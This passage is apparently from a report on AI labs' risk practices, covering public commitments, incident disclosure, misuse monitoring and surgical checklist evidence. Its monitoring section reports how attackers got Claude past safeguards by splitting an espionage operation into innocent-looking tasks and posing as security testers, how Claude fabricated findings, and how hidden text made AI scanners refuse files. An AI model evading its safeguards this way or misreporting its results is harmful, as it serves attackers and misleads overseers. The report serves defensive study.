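The tabled messages show that Australian officials worried that OpenAI would make a public statement before the government was ready. A lab should tell the affected organisation first and agree on a date for any public statement. But the organisation shouldn't be able to postpone that date forever, because other people may be running the same vulnerable software.

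### Statements about the pace of development

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside labs, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to letting the evaluators in whatever other companies did. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, while Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

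Readers had reason to be suspicious of all four, because a lab benefits when its competitors slow down, whether it is leading or trying to catch up. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a paper on international relations, describes the general problem that people can't credibly share private information when others know they have an incentive to misrepresent it.

One solution is to make insincerity expensive. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applies this idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). It defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it doesn't follow through. There are four mechanisms:

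- **Tying hands** means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as Altman's promise about evaluators.
- **Sunk costs** are costs that the sender accepts from the start, such as a large investment in test facilities.
- **Installment costs** fall due later and continue, such as those of regular verification. Embedded evaluators fit here. So does Anthropic's early decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similar product, which is an example from the brief.
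- **Reducible costs** come at the beginning, but the sender can recover them over time. Investment in more interpretable models is an example.

A signal is informative if it costs an insincere lab more than a sincere one. Let *B* be the benefit of being believed, *c*ₛ the cost to a lab that means what it says and *c*ᵢ the cost to one that doesn't. Only the sincere lab will send the signal if

*c*ₛ < *B* < *c*ᵢ.

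Suppose being believed is worth $100 million to a lab (all figures are invented). Hosting evaluators costs a sincere lab $20 million in staff time and security. It costs an insincere lab $300 million, because the evaluators would expose its real plans and customers would leave. The insincere lab won't invite them, so outsiders can treat an invitation as evidence of sincerity. They learn almost nothing from a supportive post on social media, because either lab can publish one for free.

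By this standard, Musk's reply was not very informative. Altman's promise was more informative, and OpenAI at least partly fulfilled it two months later through agreements with outside assessors. Meta's delay was a real sacrifice even though Zuckerberg argued against a general slowdown, so a company can act more cautiously than it talks. Amodei's commitment was stronger than his other two proposals because it didn't depend on anyone else. But in February Anthropic had dropped an earlier pledge to pause development, so it was fair to ask what the company would lose by breaking the new one.

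The wording of a commitment also affects how easily a lab can escape it. Lehane wrote that OpenAI would slow or stop development when proceeding would pose "an unacceptable safety risk". He gave no measure of what is unacceptable, so outsiders would struggle to show that the company had broken the commitment. Saunders, who worked at OpenAI for three years, recommends that anyone in a race write down a plan for stopping and the conditions for doing so, such as a lead so large that there is no need to go faster. He also warns against racing "your own shadow", which means hurrying because of an unchecked belief that competitors are close.

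Even a sincere and costly signal can be misread. CSET points out that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that several signals from the same sender can contradict one another. OpenAI published Lehane's call for shared rules on slowing down less than a week after advertising Astra's near-perfect score, and a competitor could reasonably have given more weight to the score.

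### Questions for the three kinds of statement

These questions apply to any statement that someone outside the lab will read or hear. Live interviews and personal posts are hard to cover. After Astra's launch, for example, ARC Prize's François Chollet gave the lower score as 66% in a post, although the foundation's own table had 62.7%. Staff who often speak in public should therefore go through the questions before an interview, with the figures they expect to use.

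| Statement | Question | Evidence | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability claim | Did all the models in the comparison take the test under the same conditions? | The harness, settings and date for each score | If no, print the like-for-like score next to the headline or drop the comparison |
| Capability claim | Does the organisation that runs the test accept the conclusion? | Its written reply | If no, cut the conclusion or print the objection |
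| Capability claim | Does this version change a figure that the lab has already published? | A dated log of all published figures | If yes, give the old figure, the new one and the reason |
| Incident | Could anyone outside the lab be exposed or need to act? | What the logs show so far, and a list of what is still unknown | If yes or unknown, notify them within 48 hours and set a date for an update |
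| Incident | Has someone who can act confirmed that they received the notice? | A reply from a named person | If not within a day, telephone and contact the national cybersecurity agency |
| Pace | What would an outsider see if the lab broke this commitment? | A measure, a deadline and someone outside the lab who will check | If nothing, call it an opinion instead of a commitment |
| Pace | Does recent evidence support what the draft says about competitors? | Test results and public records from the past three months | If no, leave the claim out |

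The 48-hour limit is a suggestion based on OpenAI's later notice to New South Wales. A lab could choose a shorter limit, but it should run from when someone first suspects an incident. If it ran from when the lab had confirmed all the facts, the lab could investigate for four weeks before giving notice and still meet the limit.

### False statements and silence

California's SB 53 sets a legal minimum for some of these statements. It prohibits developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about how they implement or comply with their published safety frameworks. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Large developers can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per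 violation.

The rule probably doesn't cover a misleading comparison of benchmark scores, because a score is not usually a statement about catastrophic risk. The Medicare break-in was also far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe. And the rule applies only to what a company says. Other parts of the law require reports of certain incidents, but a lawyer may still advise saying as little as possible to avoid a penalty for a misleading statement.

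A checklist on competitive dynamics can also push staff to withhold information. Suppose a safety team finds that a new training method makes models more likely to deceive their users. A reviewer might object that announcing the finding would reveal the method, alarm investors or encourage a less careful competitor. As with withheld papers, a sincere objection can also spare the lab embarrassment. But competitors who don't hear about the problem may adopt the same method, so withholding the finding could make the race more dangerous without slowing it.

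The GPT-4 forecasts give no support for that kind of silence. They concerned how loudly a company should promote a product, and a lab can promote a model quietly while publishing everything it knows about the model's faults. The checklist can keep the two apart with a few further items:

- **Is this a warning to someone who may be at risk?** If so, it skips the review of competitive dynamics. The reviewer can comment on the wording, but can't delay the notice.
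- **Would the lab publish this finding if it were flattering?** If so, it publishes the unflattering one too. OpenAI passed this test when it reported that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor.
- **Which sentence would help a competitor?** The reviewer has to mark it, and the authors remove only that sentence. In the example, they could leave out how the training method works and still report that it led to deception.
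- **When will the lab reconsider?** Anything that it withholds goes on a list with an expiry date, such as 30 days. After that date it publishes the item, unless a director who doesn't work in communications or sales signs for another delay.
- **Could an employee who disagrees say so in public without losing money?** If not, the lab changes the contract.

The last item comes from experience at OpenAI. Saunders describes agreements under which departing employees could lose vested equity worth millions of dollars if they said anything negative about the company. Current employees didn't know about the agreements. He points out that the company could have dismissed a member of its safety advisory group who disagreed with a decision, then pressed that person to sign away the right to discuss it. OpenAI took steps to undo the arrangement only after it became public and the company came under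 pressure.

Directors can also use the list to compare how often the lab publishes favourable and unfavourable findings. If it published 38 of 40 favourable findings last year but only 5 of 20 unfavourable ones (invented figures), concern about competitors is unlikely to explain the difference, because favourable findings are usually the ones that make competitors hurry. The comparison works only if researchers register each study before they know its result, because otherwise unfavourable findings may never reach the list.

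## Monitoring a deployed model

After a release, a lab can see how people misuse a model instead of having to predict it. Koessler and Schuett suggest a checklist on which staff list the instances of misuse that have occurred. But staff can list only the cases they know about, so they also need a process for finding cases and using them to improve safeguards.

### From a flag to a changed safeguard

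The process has five steps:

1. Software flags a conversation or an account. OpenAI also learns of possible incidents from employees, users, regulators and the press.
2. A reviewer decides whether the flag is a false alarm.
3. If the misuse is real, the lab restricts or bans the account and looks for others that belong to the same people.
4. Someone judges whether the case shows a risk that the lab hasn't assessed.
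5. If it does, the lab changes the model, its safeguards or its checklists.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a similar process for the team that investigates misuse of its Claude models, but that process goes straight from banning accounts to strengthening safeguards. The fourth step is easy to leave out because a ban seems to resolve the case and investigators have other cases to handle.

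A checklist helps when a reviewer has a single case to sort, since different reviewers should treat similar cases alike. It also helps every few months, when staff look at all the recent cases together and may notice patterns that nobody saw in individual cases. It is no use in the first step of monitoring, because there are too many conversations for a person to go through, and even at one second each, 10 million would take almost four months without a break.

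### Ten harmful conversations in 10 million

Suppose people have 10 million conversations a day with a model, and 10 of these are seriously harmful. A detector catches 95% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. (These numbers are invented.) On an average day it flags 9.5 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a thousand is correct.

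As with the detector for GPT-2's text, most flags are wrong because real cases are so rare. If *p* is the share of conversations that are harmful, *t* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of harmless conversations that it flags, then the share of flags that are right is

*p*·*t* / (*p*·*t* + (1 − *p*)·*f*).

Here *p* is one in a million. Raising *t* to 100% would hardly change the result. For half of the flags to be right, *f* would have to fall from one in a thousand to about one in a million.

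A lab can add a second stage, in which a slower and more expensive AI model reads each flagged conversation along with the account's recent history. Suppose this stage keeps the flag on 90% of the harmful conversations and 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 10 | 9,999,990 |
| After the detector | 9.5 | About 10,000 |
| After the second stage | 8.55 | About 100 |

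With the second stage, about one flag in 13 is correct. If a person needs ten minutes to review each flag, the daily review time falls from about 1,670 hours to 18. The second stage also protects privacy, because people read about 100 harmless conversations a day instead of 10,000. But the lab misses an average of 1.45 harmful conversations a day instead of 0.5.

The second stage may do less well than this, because the harmless conversations that reach it are the ones the detector wrongly flagged. Both stages can mistake a vaccine researcher's question for a dangerous one. If the second stage kept 10% of the false alarms, only about one in 118 of the remaining flags would be correct. The second stage should therefore use evidence that the detector didn't have, such as who the customer is.

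Attackers may also try to manipulate an AI reviewer. ynet's *גוגל* reports that Google found a criminal group had hidden extreme text in malicious code so that AI-based security scanners would refuse to process the file. If an AI reviewer refuses to read a conversation, the lab should send that conversation to a person rather than treat it as harmless.

A lab's response to a flag should depend on how likely the flag is to be right. Refusing a single answer is a mild measure, so a lab may accept 10,000 mistaken refusals a day on the most dangerous topics. If it banned every account after one flag, it would cut off about a thousand innocent customers for each guilty one.

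Repeated flags are much better evidence than a single flag. If the detector's mistakes are independent, an innocent customer who has 200 conversations a month has only about a two-in-a-million chance of getting five or more flags that month. But the mistakes often aren't independent, since a virologist may set off the detector every day. Five flags are therefore a good reason for a person to review the account, but not for an automatic ban.

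### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

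Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next stage.

The group's requests were hard to recognise as an attack because its software divided the work into technical tasks that each looked legitimate, and the operators claimed to work for cybersecurity firms testing defences. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Investigators then found that Claude had handled several operations per second at peak times, far more than a person could direct one by one. Claude had also taken in much more data than it wrote, which suggested that it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a reader.

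Over the next ten days, Anthropic mapped the campaign, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Banning accounts one by one can warn attackers that someone has noticed them, but waiting would have left the victims exposed for longer. Anthropic later improved the classifiers it uses to detect cyber misuse and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. It also added the attack pattern to its policies on cyber harm.

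Anthropic had already reported hacking with Claude's help that summer, but people had directed those attacks closely. In the new campaign, the attackers left most of the work to Claude. A reviewer who looked only at the subject of the conversations could still have called the case familiar, because it also involved hacking and relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source security tools. The question of whether a case is new should therefore cover how people use the model as well as what they use it for.

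The evidence comes from Anthropic alone, which could see only what the group did with Claude. The company says when it detected the campaign but not when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell how long it went unnoticed. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by claiming to have obtained login details that didn't work. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Investigators also have reason to check with the supposed victims before believing a model's record of its success.

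### The newest threat reports

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), this way of working had spread by the following summer to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. The report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including a new category, the use of Claude to write software for conventional weapons such as guided rockets and armed drones. Anthropic responded with new classifiers for weapons development and high-yield explosives. The fifth step worked as it should, but in one case the response came after a group in northern Yemen had test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success.

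A separate analysis by Anthropic covers 832 accounts the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concludes that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones mainly in how they coordinate the work, rather than in technical skill. Reviewers therefore shouldn't dismiss a case because the person behind it seems to be a beginner.

The newest of the reports is Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), from 16 November. According to am730's *Google威脅情報報告*, Google observed for the first time an AI agent that turned security patches into working attacks without human involvement. Google disabled accounts that had misused its Gemini models and used its findings to strengthen the models' protections. Google's previous report, ten weeks earlier, had still found human attackers involved, according to Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks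 becoming more autonomous* (2026). This is only one case, but a lab that had assessed this risk in September would already have had a reason to reassess it.

OpenAI's report of 8 October covers influence operations. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* describes a Russian operation that ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently believed it was genuine. OpenAI rated the operation's impact at the second-highest level on a scale that researchers use, the first time an operation it had disrupted had reached that level. An Iranian operation placed nearly 100 articles in real media under seven invented names. The earliest article appeared in July 2025, more than a year before OpenAI announced that it had banned the operation's accounts.

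These cases matter to OpenAI because it has few other safeguards against this risk. In its governance framework, OpenAI describes its approach to harmful manipulation as exploratory and says that monitoring after release is a better safeguard than testing beforehand. But the conversations can mislead investigators about an operation's impact. The Russian operators asked OpenAI's models to help them find events they could falsely take credit for.

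Threat reports can give a lab ideas for what to look for, but they can't show whether misuse is becoming more common. They contain only cases that a lab detected and decided to publish, and Anthropic describes the cases in its own reports as notable and novel rather than typical.

### What a lab can't see

Some harm isn't visible in any single conversation. Anthropic found a network of fake dating apps in which Claude posed as real people and wrote about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app. Users who believed they were talking to a person paid to continue, but the payments took place outside the conversations. Investigators needed information about the business behind the apps, which a better detector for conversations would not have given them.

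Attackers can also spread their work over many accounts. If a group divides 100 suspicious tasks among 50 accounts, each may get only two flags and stay below a limit of five. A campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts at its peak. Its purpose was distillation, training a model on another model's answers. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, the traffic moved to another. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation. Labs therefore have to look for links between accounts, such as shared networks or payment methods, and act against the whole group.

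A ban may not last. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making a virus more transmissible. The case could have been closed there, but Anthropic investigated because the work was to take place at a military institute. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. Anthropic imposed bans, but the operator was back within days. The platform also used other companies' models for requests that Claude would refuse, so a fall in flagged requests at one lab may only mean that the misuse has moved.

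The operator also used a service with zero data retention, under which no one keeps the content of conversations. Law firms and hospitals have good reasons to want such a service, but it leaves investigators with little to examine. A lab could offer it only to customers whose identity it has checked, and could run automatic detectors on conversations before the content disappears. Neither measure would help much if a trusted customer resold its access.

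Monitoring intrudes on people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It withheld the names of the scientists in its biology cases because it did not claim that they meant harm and publicity could endanger them. In two cases about toxins, the classifier allowed most of the work by design, because the same research could lead to medicines. Anthropic concluded that it could safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to trusted users, which means collecting more information about who they are.

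If a model's weights are public, its maker can't watch or ban anyone who runs a copy. ynet reports that one Chinese espionage group installs open models in its victims' cloud systems, out of reach of the monitoring that commercial services do. The maker can still learn from public incident reports and from companies that host the model, but it can use what it learns only to improve the next release.

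No lab sees everything an attacker does, even when it controls the model being used. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and that some groups use several AI models. Labs can see more of this activity by sharing what they find, which is why Anthropic includes sharing in its process.

### When to assess the model again

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework gives three examples of events that could undermine its reasons for accepting a model's risks:

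- Further training materially changes what the model can do.
- New uses or integrations with other systems materially increase the risk.
- A serious incident occurs.

In such cases OpenAI completes a new risk assessment and updates its Model Report, the document that records the results. It may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or suspects that the risks have changed.

A new kind of misuse should also trigger a reassessment, even if nobody has yet suffered serious harm. The espionage group misused an existing version of Claude in a new way by using software that coordinated many copies of it. A new tool should trigger a reassessment too. If a chatbot gains access to email, an earlier assessment of its replies doesn't cover what it can do with that access.

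Apart from these triggers, OpenAI decides at least every six months whether to update the report for its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU Code.

The first two exceptions have weaknesses. Attackers can find better ways to use a model's capabilities even when those capabilities stay the same, so staff should check the misuse records before they claim this exception. A planned release can also fall through, as GPT-6.1 Astra's did in the autumn of 2026. A lab that skips an update because a successor is coming should have to complete it if the successor doesn't arrive on time.

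### Reports the law requires

Some incidents also trigger a legal deadline for reporting. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require reports to state authorities. Companies that sign the EU Code report to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

| Rules | Incidents | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
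| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, such as harm from a catastrophic risk, or death or injury after a lab loses control of a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | Safety incidents involving the most advanced models | 72 hours |
| EU Code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
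| EU Code | Deaths | 10 days |
| EU Code | Other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Under the Code, a company also sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

Many cases of misuse will fall outside these rules. For example, the espionage campaign probably wouldn't have met SB 53's definition, because a handful of break-ins is far from a catastrophe and there is no sign that anyone died or was injured. A lab still has to decide quickly whether the rules apply. Anthropic's investigation took ten days, which is longer than New York's deadline and two of the Code's four deadlines. In its framework, OpenAI promises to report within the required deadlines, using information from its investigation and remediation. Staff who follow that process need to send a first report before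 the investigation is complete.

### A checklist for cases and for periodic reviews

The following questions are for reviewers who handle individual cases and for a team that meets every three months. The team meets twice as often as OpenAI's minimum because Google's findings changed noticeably in ten weeks.

| Occasion | Question | Evidence | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single case | Do other accounts share its instructions, payment details or network? | A search across accounts | If yes, keep the case open until someone has examined the whole group |
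| Single case | Is this misuse, or this way of using the model, missing from the lab's records? | A searchable log of earlier cases | If yes, assess the new risk within two weeks |
| Single case | Could the law require a report? | The table of deadlines, and the time when staff first suspected an incident | If yes or unknown, tell the legal team the same day |
| Periodic review | Has the model gained tools, training or a new group of customers since the last assessment? | The log of changes | If yes, run the lighter tests and decide whether a full assessment is necessary |
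| Periodic review | Did any banned group return within a month? | Links between new and banned accounts | If yes, change how the lab checks new customers |
| Periodic review | Does the detector miss more staged misuse than before? | The same staged cases, plus new ones | If yes, repair it and search recent records again |

Reviewers should not close a case just because a safeguard blocked the request. They can skip the question about other accounts for trivial violations, since a search for each of 100 flags a day would take most of their time.

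The last question relies on staged misuse because a lab can't measure how much misuse its detector misses by reading random conversations. In the earlier example, only one in every 20 million conversations is a harmful one that the detector missed, so reviewers might read for years without finding one. But staged cases include only misuse that the testers thought of. Other labs' threat reports are a good source of new cases, because a group that one lab has banned may already be using another lab's model.

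## Whether checklists work and how to write one

The best-known evidence that checklists can prevent serious harm comes from hospitals, where researchers can count deaths and complications. Some studies found large improvements, but at least one very large study found almost none. The reasons for the difference matter more to an AI lab than the average result, because they show what else has to be in place for a checklist to work.

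### Surgery, intensive care and aviation

The World Health Organization (WHO) developed a 19-item checklist for surgical teams, who go through it aloud before anaesthesia, just before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, they confirm the patient's identity and count the sponges. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested it in eight hospitals, from Toronto to Ifakara in rural Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a major complication from 11% to 7%.

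Ontario later required its hospitals to report publicly on their use of surgical checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. The checklists may have saved some lives, but the data all but rule out a reduction in deaths of nearly half, like the one seen at the eight hospitals.

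Checklists had one of their greatest successes in intensive-care units, mostly in Michigan. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost and colleagues, 2006) reports on 103 units that tried to prevent infections from catheters in large veins. Doctors had to follow five practices, such as washing their hands and cleaning the patient's skin with a particular disinfectant. The average infection rate fell from 7.7 per 1,000 days of catheter use to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. But the checklist was only one part of the programme. The units also put all the supplies on one cart, regularly told staff how many infections had occurred, and let staff stop a doctor who skipped a step, except in emergencies.

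In aviation, researchers have mainly studied why checklists fail. Several airline crashes in the 1980s, in which crews had misused checklists, led to a programme of research, including Asaf Degani and Earl Wiener's work on cockpit checklists. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) summarises the findings. Aircraft manufacturers often wrote the checklists, and airlines seldom adapted them to their own procedures. Pilots skipped items or ran several together when they thought another check already covered them, and so missed critical actions. The researchers concluded that the checklist was only the "outer shell" of the problem, and that the airline's processes and culture largely determined whether it worked. The findings include no estimate of how many crashes a good checklist prevents.

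### Why the results differ

Many surgical teams may not have used the checklist properly. A hospital can report that it completed the form for nearly every operation even if a nurse ticked the boxes alone while the surgeon started operating. *Surgical checklists*, an article on the human factors involved, calls the evaluations of the WHO checklist overwhelmingly positive but adds that its use has sometimes fallen short. Even in the eight pilot hospitals, teams completed a full set of six basic safety steps for only 57% of patients after adopting the checklist, up from 34% before.

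*Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* links better use of a checklist to fewer deaths. But the study was retrospective, and teams may complete the checklist less thoroughly in emergencies, when patients are more likely to die. The link could therefore exist even if the checklist had no effect.

A second explanation is that the benefits come largely from the programme around the checklist. Each of the eight hospitals had a local leader and the support of its management, and Haynes and colleagues told the leaders where their hospitals were falling short before the checklist was introduced. Three hospitals also changed where they gave antibiotics. A legal requirement to use a checklist doesn't by itself provide any of this.

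The results for individual hospitals suggest that the six safety steps can't explain the whole improvement.

| Hospital | Patients who received all six steps, before and after | Patients with complications, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 94.1%, 94.2% | 11.6%, 7.0% |
| Site 2 | 3.6%, 55.3% | 7.8%, 6.3% |
| Site 4 | 67.1%, 63.7% | 7.5%, 5.5% |
| Site 5 | 0%, 0% | 21.4%, 5.5% |

At Site 5, no patient received all six steps in either period, because teams hardly ever recorded an examination of the patient's airway. But the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, which would explain why wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The 40% fall in complications at Site 1 is harder to explain, because its teams already followed nearly all the steps. Like the other seven hospitals, Site 1 had no formal team briefings before the checklist. The checklist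 required staff to introduce themselves by name and discuss what might go wrong, which may have made it easier for a junior nurse to speak up. Haynes and colleagues couldn't measure how well teams did this, so this explanation is a guess. Some of the change could also be chance, since Site 1 had only about 500 patients in each period.

The studies also have weak designs. Haynes and colleagues compared the same operating rooms before and after the checklist was introduced, rather than rooms with and without it, because staff who used it in one room would have carried the habit to the next. With this design, improvements that would have happened anyway can look like effects of the checklist. A hospital that has had an unusually bad few months, for example, will probably do better in the next few. Haynes and colleagues kept the study under a year to limit the influence of longer trends, and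 the overall result remained significant when they left out any one hospital. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew about the study. Having an observer in the room made no difference to the result, but this doesn't rule out a more general effect of taking part.

Ontario's study was much larger but also compared results before and after, and three months may be too short for a team to change its habits. Its hospitals may also have had less to gain. In the four pilot hospitals in rich countries, the death rate fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which was not statistically significant. Their complication rate did fall significantly, from 10.3% to 7.1%, so wealth can't explain the whole difference between the studies.

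These explanations are compatible, and the available data can't show how much each contributes. Even so, it is fairly clear that a checklist can help when an organisation trains people, measures results and changes how the work is done. There is little reason to expect much from a form that people are simply ordered to fill in.

### What carries over to an AI lab

Surgeons and pilots repeat known steps. A surgical team knows that the sponge count has to be right, and if it is wrong, someone usually finds out soon. A lab deciding whether to publish a paper has no such list of correct actions, and it may never learn that the paper helped someone do harm. The 36% fall in complications at eight hospitals using a checklist is therefore not a reason to expect the same fall in AI incidents.

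Madaio and colleagues think structural engineering is a better model. Engineers use checklists to ensure that the people involved in a building have met and discussed its risks, many of which nobody knows in advance. This is the closest comparison for a lab, but it has the least evidence. There is little research on whether these checklists work, perhaps because buildings take so long to fail and each project is different.

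Some of the medical evidence should still apply to AI labs because it concerns how people work together. A pause before an irreversible step gives someone a chance to object, and a junior researcher may find interrupting a senior one as hard as a nurse finds interrupting a surgeon. The Michigan rule that staff can stop a doctor doesn't depend on anything specific to medicine.

A lab can't repeat the surgical study by counting disasters. The lab in the earlier invented example makes 400 small decisions a year. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 40% drop in incidents, it would need about 157,000 decisions with the checklist and as many without it, and each set would take nearly 400 years.

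It could instead test whether the checklist helps people notice problems. A separate team could write project proposals with known flaws and give them to reviewers, some of whom use the checklist. If reviewers found half the flaws without it and three quarters with it (again invented figures), about 60 flawed proposals in each group would be enough. The lab should assign whole teams to one group or the other, for the same reason that Haynes and colleagues didn't randomise operating rooms, which would require somewhat more proposals. The test would show only whether people notice the kinds of flaw its designers planted, but a checklist that fails even this test is unlikely to be worth the time.

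### A fairness checklist designed with practitioners

Madaio and colleagues asked 48 people who build AI systems at 12 technology companies what they would want from a checklist on fairness issues, such as whether a hiring tool treats men and women alike. They held 14 interviews, then two rounds of workshops. Participants marked items that would be easy or difficult and discussed stories in which a team used the checklist well or badly. The researchers revised the checklist after each round.

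Most work on fairness depended on individuals who cared about it. Engineers noticed problems by chance and discussed them with whoever sat nearby. People who raised concerns risked a reputation for slowing everyone down, and some worried about their careers. One participant said that without an official point at which to speak up, the only option was to be "this annoying squeaky wheel". A checklist could reduce these risks, because a person who asks a required question is just following the process.

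Some participants feared that a checklist would make it look as if teams could guarantee fairness by following a procedure, and others expected teams to game any numerical target. Madaio and colleagues therefore left out fixed thresholds and used prompts such as "scrutinize" to start a discussion.

A checklist can use closed questions and decision rules for matters of fact and still leave matters of judgement to discussion. A yes/no question is enough to establish whether a dataset contains medical records, but the team needs to discuss whether the benefit of using them justifies the danger, because a yes/no question would hide the judgement involved. The checklist can use the factual answer to decide when that discussion has to take place and who has to attend. For example, if the dataset contains medical records, the team meets a privacy specialist before using it.

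Interviews and workshops can show what practitioners want, but not whether a checklist makes any product fairer. The participants came mostly through social media, mailing lists and personal contacts, so they were probably more interested in fairness than their colleagues. Fairness problems also differ from catastrophic risks in that a company can often measure them in an existing product. In February 2026, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that the use of established risk management methods for the most advanced AI was still comparatively limited. A lab that introduces a risk checklist should therefore test it as it would test a new safeguard.

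### Seven rules for writing a checklist

The following rules draw on this evidence, but no trial has tested them as a set in an AI lab.

1. Use few items. Pilots skipped items that seemed redundant, and researchers with a long form will do the same. The WHO spread its 19 items over three pauses, so no team has to go through them all at once. In an announcement of the surgical results, Harvard School of Public Health's *hospital sites demonstrate surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications*, checklists "must be short, extremely simple, and carefully tested in the real world".
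2. Choose a clear trigger, preferably a moment when work stops anyway. Most of the practitioners in the fairness study could name such a moment for each stage of a project. If people have to interrupt urgent work to fill in a form, they will usually finish the work first.
3. Ask for evidence beside each answer. Otherwise a recorded answer looks the same as a verified one, and the careful employee spends an hour on a box that a careless one ticks in a second.
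4. Attach a decision rule to each question before anyone answers it. Someone who has just discovered an inconvenient answer is badly placed to decide how much it matters.
5. Pick a reviewer who doesn't profit from a yes. If a manager's bonus depends on a launch, even an honest manager may find weak evidence convincing. The reviewer also needs enough knowledge to disagree with a specialist.
6. Keep a record that someone can audit, with the names, the times and any later changes to the answers. After an incident, the lab has to know whether the question was missing, someone answered it wrongly, or a reviewer ignored the answer. Each of these needs a different repair.
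7. Print a date of revision on the form and name the person responsible. Koessler and Schuett advise labs to update checklists when they identify new risks, but an outdated question does nothing to attract attention. A fixed date makes someone look at it. The reviser should also delete items, because a checklist that only ever grows will soon break the first rule.

Labs should adapt a checklist to each team instead of copying one from elsewhere. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, points out that general-purpose resources can lack the relevance or detail people need to use them. Airlines had the same problem with aircraft manufacturers' checklists. But a team that adapts its own checklist may remove the questions it dislikes, so the reviewer should approve any deletion.

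### From a vague question to a usable one

One AI checklist that Madaio and colleagues cite includes the question "Do you currently have a process to classify and assess potential risks" from the use of a product. A company can truthfully answer yes even if nobody follows the process. The answer also applies to the whole company, so it will be the same for a harmless spelling tool and an agent that can spend customers' money.

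To fix the question, the writer first has to pick a decision. Suppose a team wants to launch a feature that lets an AI agent make purchases. The lab needs to know whether someone has looked seriously for ways to abuse the feature, and whether the team has dealt with the findings.

| Part | Usable version |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The team asks for a launch date |
| Question | Has someone outside the team tried to make the agent spend money without the customer's consent, in the version that customers will get? |
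| Evidence | A dated report with the number of attempts, every success and the tester's name |
| Decision rule | If no, there is no launch date. If any attempt succeeded, the team fixes the fault and the tester tries again |
| Reviewer | A member of the security team whose pay doesn't depend on the launch |
| Record | The form and the report go into a log that the product team can't edit |
| Revision | In six months, or after the first case of an unauthorised purchase |

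The new question covers much less than the old one. It leaves out privacy and harm to shops, for instance, so the team may need two or three more questions. But two people who look at the same report should give the same answer. Before a lab puts any question on a form, a good test is to give it to several employees with the same evidence. If they disagree, the lab can rewrite the question.

### How checklists fail

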